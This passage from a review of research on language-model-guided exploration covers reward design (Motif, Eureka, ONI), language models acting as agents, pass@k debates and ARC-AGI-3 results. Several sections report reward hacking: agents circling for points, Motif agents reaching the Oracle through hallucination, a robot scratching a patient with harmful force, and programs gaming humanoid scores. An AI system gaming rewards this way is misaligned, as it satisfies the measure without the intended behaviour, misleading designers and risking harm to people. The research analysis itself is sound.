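The instruction to go down the dungeon had the smallest effect, probably because the judge read only the game's messages and so couldn't reward progress that they didn't mention. The three messages with the highest scores under that instruction were "In what direction?", "The door resists!" and "You can see again.", none of which mentions stairs or depth.

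Rewording a prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning did not significantly change the game score, but it led to a completely different strategy on the Oracle task. An average score can therefore fail to show how much an agent's behaviour depends on the exact prompt.

### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs recordings of varied play before training can start, but getting an agent to produce varied play is the hard part in an environment with sparse reward. Zheng and colleagues' ONI doesn't need these recordings, because its language model judges messages while the agent is playing and the reward changes as the judgements arrive.

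The agent takes more than 25,000 steps a second, far faster than a language model can label captions, so it doesn't wait for the labels. During two billion steps, Llama 3.1 labelled about 810,000 captions, or one for every 2,500 steps.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning a language model's judgements into rewards. A lookup table stores each message that the language model has labelled helpful or unhelpful, and rewards the helpful ones whenever they reappear. A classifier learns to predict those labels, so it can also reward messages that the language model hasn't labelled. A ranking model learns from comparisons between pairs of messages, as in Motif.

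The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well, and it didn't need the billion steps of recorded play. With no task reward, it beat Motif on three of four measures of progress. The lookup table came close, but when the researchers discarded 99% of the labels, its performance fell sharply and the classifier's did not. The ranking model did no better than the classifier, even though a ranking model can reward a large pile of gold more than a few coins. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents see only a small fraction of NetHack's messages early in the game, so simple labels are enough.

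Zheng and colleagues also tried a version of ELLM's similarity reward that needs much less computation, because it combines the meanings of individual words and ignores their order. It did about as well as Motif and ONI on the standard tasks. They then gave this simpler reward and ONI two opposite goals, which they summarise as "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold". These phrases contain the same seven words. The simpler reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically, while ONI produced one that concentrated on gold and one that concentrated on fighting. So the standard tasks didn't require a judge that can interpret whole sentences, but more specific instructions did.

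### Building skills from descriptions

In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) used Motif's method to train several skills instead of one general style of play. They described five skills for NetHack: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to find out whether items are cursed. For each skill, a language model compared pairs of observations, and a reward model learned those preferences. Messages alone didn't give enough context for such specific judgements, so the researchers added the dungeon level, the player's experience level, and what had changed over the previous 100 steps.

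Another language model wrote code that decides when each skill can start and when it should stop. After training, a user describes a new task in words, and the language model writes a short program that switches between the skills. The agent then attempts the task with no further training. The table shows success rates for reaching three places in the dungeon:

| Destination | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Agent trained on the task reward and game score |
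| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

MaestroMotif also had some success on three multi-part tasks at which every other method the researchers tested failed completely. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then reach Delphi. It succeeded 7.9% of the time.

The skills had to be trained together. When the agent practised each skill in separate games, it failed to learn most of them, because it couldn't practise trading, for example, until it could explore well enough to find a shop. When it switched between skills within a game, it learned the basic ones first, which let it reach places where it could practise the others.

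Some of MaestroMotif's advantage came from people choosing skills that suited the tests. That choice also limits what the agent can discover, because it can do only what combinations of these skills allow. The agent might still combine them in unexpected ways, but Klissarov and colleagues measured only success on tasks they had set.

### Writing the reward as a program

A reward can also take the form of a program, which people can read and edit. It can use any quantity in a simulator, such as the distance between a robot's fingers and a pen. In Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, the language model GPT-4 wrote such programs for simulated robots through repeated trial and error:

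1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward programs.
2. A new agent trains on each program.
3. An evaluator supplied by the designers measures how well each agent performs the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, its result, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs.

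In one revision, GPT-4 made the reward for turning an object fall off more steeply with error, changed the formula for the fingers' distance from the object, and added a penalty for spinning it too fast. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the process five times, producing 400 reward programs per task.

The Eureka paper compares its generated rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. It reports that Eureka beat the expert rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, covering 10 kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the more detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the headline figure appears to include ties.

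Ma and colleagues used training settings that other researchers had tuned for the expert rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose among hundreds of programs by the same measure of success that the comparison used. An expert who could run 400 trials might have improved the original rewards too.

Feedback was important. Removing the record of how each part of the reward changed lowered the average score on the first collection of tasks by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than a single round of 32.

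Ma and colleagues then trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which they say had not been done before. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, and then practised the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. It learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Agents trained on only one of these stages couldn't complete a single turn.

### Is a different reward an original one?

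Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with the expert rewards. Most correlations were weak, and they were generally weaker on harder tasks. In the few cases where the correlation was negative, Eureka's rewards worked much better than the expert ones. The researchers conclude that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design, some of which go against human intuition.

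This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing the experts' formulas, but only weak evidence that the agents behaved in original ways. Suppose a robot hand moves steadily towards a cup. One program gives a reward of 10 minus the distance, which rises with every step. Another rewards the reduction in distance since the previous step, which stays constant. The two rewards are uncorrelated along this path, but both favour moving straight to the cup. More generally, potential-based bonuses can change the reward at every step without changing which policies are best.

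In another of Eureka's tests, GPT-4 started from an expert's reward instead of from nothing, and the resulting reward was better than both the expert's and ordinary Eureka's on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, Eureka's advantage came mainly from finding better ways to teach behaviour that people had already specified.

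A larger comparison also suggests that the search for new rewards soon narrows. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested Eureka and five later methods with the same amount of training. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards, was the strongest on three of four collections of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest. Most of the reward programs were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, including keeping the version of the agent from the best point in its training and summarising the feedback.

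### Why the first attempt often fails

A language model's first attempt at a reward can be close to a lottery. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* shows this on the key-and-door puzzle and similar grid worlds. The table gives average success rates over ten runs:

| Task | Task reward only | Language model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Added reward written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
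| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

On the key-and-door puzzle, the standard deviation of success rates for first attempts was 47 percentage points, about as large as it would be if each reward program either always worked or never did. Nearly all of this variation came from the language model, since success rates differed by less than one point when agents trained repeatedly on the same program. On the lava task, agents did worse with any added reward than with none, though they did almost as well with the reward written by people.

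One failed program gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps therefore earned as much as the highest possible reward for reaching the goal, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

The revisions helped partly because people had told the language model what to look for. Its instructions listed common mistakes, and it received warnings when there was numerical evidence that the agent had gained reward by exploiting one of them. Without either the list or the warnings, revised rewards succeeded only 68.6% of the time on the key-and-door puzzle and 11.5% in the corridor. With the list but no warnings, the rates were 87.6% and 70.7%.

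The researchers then gave the same list to language models making a first attempt. In six comparisons, across three language models and two tasks, revision had no advantage that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Good advice at the start may therefore provide much of the benefit of revising later.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can reward the agent for something it hasn't done (a false positive) or withhold a reward the agent has earned (a false negative). Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied both errors in rewards from vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

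In one study, agents received a list of instructions from experts and earned a reward when video of their behaviour was similar enough to the current instruction. The researchers tested these rewards on deliberately wrong examples, which they made by adding "do not" to an instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or leaving one out. The models often still gave high scores. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs.

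Huang and colleagues tested whether missing rewards or false positives do more harm by adding errors to an accurate reward. In one version, they removed some of the correct rewards. In another, they kept all the correct rewards but added a small, one-time reward at places where the agent had achieved nothing. The false positives slowed learning more than the missing rewards did, just as deceptive reward is usually worse than sparse reward.

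They therefore designed a more cautious reward, paid at most once for each instruction:

reward = 1 − p if the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Here p is how often the model has recently judged that instruction to be complete. If it reports success on 30% of steps, the reward drops to 0.7, because a judge that reports success so often is probably wrong. The table shows the results for one version of the method, with higher numbers being better:

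| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to instructions | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Cautious version and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The uncorrected language-based reward did no better than adding nothing, and did clearly worse on two of the three tasks. The cautious version did much better than novelty alone in Montezuma's Revenge and barely better in Minigrid, but was still worse than adding nothing in Crafter. Huang and colleagues note that their tasks were unusually hard, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives, since rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help an agent explore.

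Newer judges make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how well vision-language models score videos of robots. GPT-5 mini's scores were off by 0.69 points on average, and the larger GPT-5's by 0.81. A model made for robotics, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had collapsed beside a closed drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened the drawer.

These errors matter more as judges replace written measures of success. Eureka's revisions rely on numbers, while a newer system, *RDA* (2026), has a vision-language model review images of the agent's behaviour and diagnose what went wrong. But images don't show everything. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.78 on simple tasks such as pressing a button, but at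 only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch with more than 3,000 newtons of force at one point, enough to cause severe pain. A judge would need a force reading to notice this reliably.

The official scores had flaws too. Nine agents scored at least 75% on tasks with a humanoid robot, but the raters found all nine agents' movements unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs by hand that earned comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A language model can write a reward that raises such a score without producing the movement the score's designers intended.

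### Better captions, or none

Adding more text may not always improve a reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the reward programs could use short descriptions of events in the game. When the researchers removed these descriptions from the corridor task, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. Each condition had only five runs, and the language model wrote new programs for each, so chance may explain much of the difference.

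Many environments have no captions. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) adapts Motif to them by having GPT-4 compare pairs of images and pick the more interesting one. The images come from an agent that explores by seeking situations it can't yet predict, so nobody needs to train an agent on a game score first.

SENSEI's agent also learns a model of its environment, which predicts how interesting a situation will be and how uncertain the prediction is. In a dull situation, the agent mostly looks for something more interesting, such as a key. Once it finds one, it gives more weight to uncertainty and tries actions with unknown results, such as picking up the key. This is meant to keep it from repeating whatever GPT-4 rated highly. In two small dungeon games and a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, the agent interacted with useful objects more than one that relied on uncertainty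 alone.

In *Exploring Beyond Curiosity Rewards*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) avoid written descriptions in another way, by translating the agent's observations and actions directly into the numerical codes that a language model uses for words. They report that agents learn faster than with earlier curiosity methods in four kinds of environment.

### Advice about actions

In *Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models* (Deng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a language model scores each action +1, 0 or −1, and the program adds this score to the task reward. This is the simplest form of language-based reward, but it isn't potential-based, so an agent may be able to collect it repeatedly by going in circles. The model must also score every step during training, which would be too slow for the billions of steps that NetHack agents take.

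*LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) changes how the agent explores without changing the reward. Many agents occasionally ignore their policy and pick an action at random, with every action equally likely. After each episode, LLM-Explorer gives a language model a description of the task, a sample of the agent's recent actions and its total reward. The model summarises how learning is going, and a second model sets new probabilities for the random actions.

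Suppose an agent in a game with four actions needs to move up ten times in a row. If it chooses each action with a probability of 0.25, it will succeed about once in a million tries. If the language model raises the probability of "up" to 0.7, the agent will succeed about once in 35 tries.

Across 15 Atari games, the method raised the average score relative to human players by 37% and the median by 14%. The average rose more partly because of large gains in a few games. In Freeway, where the player mostly has to keep moving up to cross a road, the score rose from about 18% of the human level to 70%. GPT-4o gave worse results than the smaller GPT-4o mini in all three games where the researchers compared them, possibly because it favoured specific actions too strongly. Each result came from only three runs.

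The researchers chose games in which the original agent already learned well, so the results provide little evidence about how the method works when reward is sparse. The language model also receives no information from the screen, and the probabilities stay the same for a whole episode. It can recommend moving up more often, but not moving up at a ladder and left at a key. This would probably make it less useful in the key-and-door puzzle, where the right action keeps changing.

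Bad advice from LLM-Explorer can waste time, but it doesn't change what earns the reward, so the agent has no incentive to follow the advice for its own sake. Bad advice can still keep the agent from finding a solution if the language model gives a necessary action a probability of zero.

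## Studies of language models that do the exploring themselves

In the experiments described so far, a language model advised or judged a separate program that did the exploring. A language model can also be the agent. It reads a description of its surroundings, writes a command such as "go east", reads the result, and writes the next command.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the usual reinforcement learning terms apply to training a language model. The policy is the model, the state is all the text so far, and an action adds one more token (a word or part of a word). The reward is often sparse because it is usually zero until the model finishes and a program checks the answer. Adding a token always has the same effect on the text, so any variety in what the agent tries has to come from the model's own choices, and a model that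 writes nearly the same solution every time is barely exploring.

A language model agent can improve through training, which changes its network, as it does for other reinforcement learning agents. It can also improve while the network stays the same, if the text it receives changes, for example because it has written notes for itself. Improving this way isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because no reward changes the policy, but much of the recent evidence comes from such agents.

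### Choosing where to return

Go-Explore, the method that saves states and later explores from them, needs rules for which states to save and which to revisit. For Montezuma's Revenge, its designers wrote these by hand, for instance by treating a state as new if the player had reached a new place or held more keys. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, replaced the rules with the judgement of GPT-4:

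1. The model receives a numbered list of saved states and picks the most promising one.
2. The program restores that state, and the model chooses a few actions from there. It also receives a list of the actions it has already tried in that state.
3. The model decides which of the resulting states are worth saving, because they help with the task or could lead to something new.

One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, the agent can compute 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. If an attempt goes wrong after the first subtraction, the agent can return to the state with 6, 9 and 13 instead of starting over. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test puzzles within 150 operations each and was on average 70.8% faster than a standard exhaustive search. GPT-4 without the archive solved 70% of them.

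The method also did well in text adventures. In one, the agent had to find a coin in a maze, seeing only one room at a time. Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method that found the coin, nearly always by the shortest route. It kept returning to rooms with untried exits and dropped those with none left.

To find out which of the model's choices mattered, Lu and colleagues replaced them one at a time. The table gives success rates:

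| Version | Game of 24 | Putting objects together in BabyAI | Cooking in a text adventure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state saved | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Original Go-Explore, guided by visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from choosing sensible actions. Choosing where to return and what to save probably helped too, but the last two columns come from 25 runs each, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The comparison puts the original Go-Explore at a disadvantage, because that method takes random actions and normally runs for millions or billions of steps, but had only 250 in BabyAI.

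Lu and colleagues hope that a language model will recognise valuable discoveries that nobody anticipated. Their tests don't measure this, because they set the goal of every task in advance. The same model also proposes the steps and decides which results to keep, which is where the objection that language keeps a search close to the familiar is strongest.

### Games without instructions

Unlike the agents in Intelligent Go-Explore, agents taking ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, are not told their goal. They receive a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules. They have to work out what the objects are, what their actions do, and what counts as winning.

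The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the median number of actions among those who finished a level became the human baseline. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. The table shows the best verified scores on games that ARC Prize keeps out of public view:

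| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

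The two setups differ in what the agent can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories to fit in its context window. These changes affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed per move. In the adapted setup, it was at least 96.7%, even with the extra reasoning turned off.

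Earlier models had the same problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and compressing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July. With both settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. An agent that keeps forgetting the rules it has worked out has to discover them again, much as an agent with a novelty bonus can forget how to return to the frontier.

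Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan moves inside it. With two Claude models, this scored about 99% on the public games in July. (Their system first used one model, then replayed the games with low scores using a stronger one and kept the better result.)

GPT-6 Astra did something similar in its notes without being set up to do so. ARC Prize reports that the model made up its own shorthand as it played, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two mechanisms. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing much more trial and error than people, even after they learned to win.

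This is strong evidence that a language model can explore an unfamiliar world efficiently, but weaker evidence that it can find unforeseen solutions. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, so an agent can at most find what the designers put there, perhaps by a shorter route.

### Does training widen or narrow the search?

These scores are for finished models, and developers now train such models partly by reinforcement learning. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether that training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more likely to give answers that it already gave occasionally.

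Both sides relied on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is therefore the better choice for a person who asks once, but not for a search that can make hundreds of attempts.

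*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models did better when both had enough attempts. The original models were already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

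Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, an unusually long run. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the original across a wide range of k, and it solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. It improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, pass@k for large k stayed level or fell.

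So the two results may both be right. If a model has already learned a lot of mathematics, a short period of training mostly makes it use its best methods more often. Longer training on tasks it has rarely seen can teach it new methods.

Pass@k can also overstate or understate what a model can do. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, so a high pass@256 may partly reflect luck. A model that can solve a problem, but only once in a thousand attempts, has about a 77% chance of failing all 256. If it then succeeds after training, the training will seem to have created an ability that the model already had.

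A language model's rare answers matter more in exploration than in everyday use. FunSearch drew about a million samples from its language model, and a model that no longer produced unusual samples would have been less useful.

### Rewarding new routes to a right answer

If training narrows a model, one remedy is to reward variety. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, start from a common training method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score, called its advantage, that compares it with the group:

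advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Hu and colleagues argue that on easy problems the model also settles on a narrow set of methods.

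ExTra adds a novelty reward, but only for correct answers:

novelty reward = 1 − (highest similarity to another answer to the same problem) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

The similarity is the cosine between embeddings, as in ELLM. The program compares each answer with the others in its group and with answers from earlier in training. It then adds the novelty reward, weighted by γ, to the advantage.

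The table works this out for three invented answers, with γ set to 0.5:

| Answer | Correct? | Highest similarity | Novelty reward | GRPO advantage | Final advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the usual method | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| B, an unusual method | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| C, unlike anything so far | No | 0.1 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

GRPO alone gives A and B the same advantage, while ExTra gives B a larger one. Answer C is the most original of the three but gets no bonus because it is wrong. If C had also been correct, all three GRPO advantages would have been zero, and the final ones would have been 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45. The model would then still have learned to use its less common methods more often, even though the problem was easy.

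Under this condition, ExTra doesn't reward an answer just for being different, so it avoids the problem of the agent that watched flowers in Pokémon Red. But it also gives no credit for a wrong answer that contains a promising idea, even though such an answer could be a valuable stepping stone.

ExTra has a separate mechanism for problems on which every answer in the group is wrong. It picks a partial solution that the model wrote with little uncertainty and has the model continue from there in a later round. This resembles Go-Explore's return to a saved state. To see why it can help, suppose that half of a model's openings lead to a right answer once in 50 attempts and the other half never do. Starting afresh succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, while continuing from a good opening succeeds once in 50. However, good openings are hard to identify. In a study of 600 partial solutions,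 low uncertainty was the best guide that Hu and colleagues found, but the correlation was only about 0.23 in magnitude.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and averaged the results over six mathematics tests:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO with returns to partial solutions | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with the novelty reward | 51.1% | 70.6% |
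| ExTra, with both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Returning to partial solutions without the novelty reward raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@16, a small example of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described. Combining it with the novelty reward raised both measures, probably because the model then had a wider range of partial solutions to return to. The gains were smaller on a second model, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

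Hu and colleagues compared ExTra with GRPO but not with the untrained model, and they stopped at 16 attempts. Their results show that a novelty reward can counteract some of the narrowing, but not whether training adds anything new. The problems also had known answers, so a model could find a new route to an answer, but the program that checked it couldn't detect a result that nobody had thought of.

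### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study from MIT, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues gave an agent neither a reward nor a task. They put thirteen copies of it on a simulated island for 30 hours each to see what the copies would do. The agent was a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, with commands for moving, jumping, and picking up, placing and throwing things. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received lists of objects and positions, but no images.

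Every hour, the program restored the island to its starting state and cleared the agent's conversation. Only the agent's files were kept, including a diary and a file of knowledge and techniques. The network never changed and there was no reward, so anything an agent learned had to be in those files.

The agents had some encouragement to explore. Their instructions described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and told them to record what they learned. Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue. The researchers also ran five agents with shorter instructions and no curious persona, but they tested learning only in agents with the persona.

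The agents built towers, climbed, wrote their names in cubes and set up games of bowling. They differed a lot from one another. One agent drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours. It never set foot on a platform, and it was the only agent that had not written down how to jump while moving.

Nearly all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, an effect Cloos and colleagues had built in to see whether anybody would find it. At least six agents also found a technique that the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. A block thrown in the middle of a jump keeps the jump's upward speed, so it flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. One agent compared throws with identical settings from the ground and from mid-jump, then predicted that a throw while falling would not go as high, and confirmed it.

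The mid-jump throw is a small creative solution. It was useful and consistent with physics, and the designers had not foreseen it. It was not new to the world, because a ball thrown from a moving bicycle also keeps the bicycle's speed.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks it had not prepared for, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of thirteen new agents whose notes were empty. Eight experienced agents and two new ones built more than two towers of five blocks, which requires making extra cubes. Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for new agents. Three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, as did more than half of the new agents. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

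To test whether the notes were responsible, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files and ran it again, five times per task:

- Without its notes on making cubes, one agent built two towers on average instead of six. Its other scores didn't change.
- Without its notes on the mid-jump throw, another took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one minute. It also got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them.
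- A third agent had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted it.

This is better evidence than observation usually provides, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. But it covers only three agents, which they selected. It also can't show that free exploration teaches more than instruction, because they compared the experienced agents with beginners, not with agents that had spent 30 hours practising assigned tasks.

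The false note shows a risk of learning in words. Agents rarely deleted their notes, so an early mistake could steer them for the rest of the run. Another agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulator does not model aerodynamics. Unlike a numerical novelty bonus, which fades as an agent revisits a place, a false claim recorded as fact can keep an agent from ever going back to check it.

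### Training on self-chosen experience

An agent's own exploration can also supply training data. In November 2026, the company Induction Labs announced such a method, called intrinsic discovery. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), a model exploring a computer's command line reached up to five times as many different states. The company used this experience to train a model of how the command line responds, with no human-supervised data at that stage. The resulting model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test it had not trained on.

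The test result is more interesting than the number of states reached, because reaching more states is useful only if they are worth reaching. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, and a specialised one might beat it for many reasons besides its exploration method. A comparison between two copies of the same model would be stronger evidence for the method, if they were trained on equal amounts of data and differed only in who or what chose that data.

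### Is it curiosity?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that today's language-model agents explore only by chance. Whatever happens during a run, the network turns text into next-token probabilities in the same way. Drawing more samples or searching through a tree of possible answers varies the output, but in their view the agent still has no improving model of its environment from which to work out where it has most to learn.

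They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context. An agent that is curious in an open-ended way must also choose what to investigate. In their example of research on a new material, an agent that thinks of many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order is sampling, while a curious agent works out which experiment would best separate the hypotheses and runs that one first.

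The definition allows an agent's predictions to be stored outside the network, for instance as written hypotheses, so the island agents come close to meeting it. The agent that studied mid-jump throws made a prediction, tested it, and kept the result for later hours. It is unclear how often the agents acted in order to learn. They spent much of their time drawing patterns, and the instruction to be curious may have partly prompted their experiments. Amayuelas and colleagues also hold that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, behaviour alone doesn't demonstrate curiosity.

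A natural way to meet the conditions would be to reward an agent for improving a language model's predictions, without retraining that model after each observation. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that a model that learns from the text in front of it can't, in general, provide an unbiased measure of information gain from its predictions over a run of limited length. It can come close if the result of each action doesn't depend on the agent's earlier actions, as when a scientist chooses among separate experiments. In most of the games in these studies, results do depend on earlier actions.

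Agents that explore well in games don't necessarily do so in research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65% when Epoch AI graded the model's work by hand. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test of innovation.

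An agent that relies on its first attempt does little exploring. One likely reason for the contrast is feedback. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 finds out quickly whether it has completed a level, and a checker can verify a mathematical proof. In most research, an agent gets no such signal that a result is finished or that a better idea exists, so it has to judge its own work. The models in Epoch AI's tests also preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent with that bias will tend to stop searching too early.

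## Case reports of unintended solutions when language guides the search

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high-scoring boat would also finish the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappear after a while. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race but scored on average 20% more than human players, according to the researchers' account, which Dharna and colleagues quote.

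This flaw would have been hard to spot by reading the scoring rule. Awarding points for targets is a sensible way to get a boat to follow a course, and Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the game had no lagoon or had placed its targets a little differently. Environments and scores can have the same kind of flaw when language guides the search, and the language model adds parts that can fail, such as the judge that scores the agent's behaviour.

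### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The clearest case comes from Motif, which turns a language model's preferences between game messages into a reward. In one NetHack task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. The environment gives a single reward of 50 when the agent is next to the Oracle. Before Motif, no agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

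In the first version of the paper by Klissarov and colleagues, agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time. Dharna and colleagues give 40% in their 2026 retelling and don't explain the difference. The higher figure may come from later runs, since Klissarov contributed to their collection.

When Klissarov and colleagues looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. Instead, a successful agent did the following:

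1. It stayed alive, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
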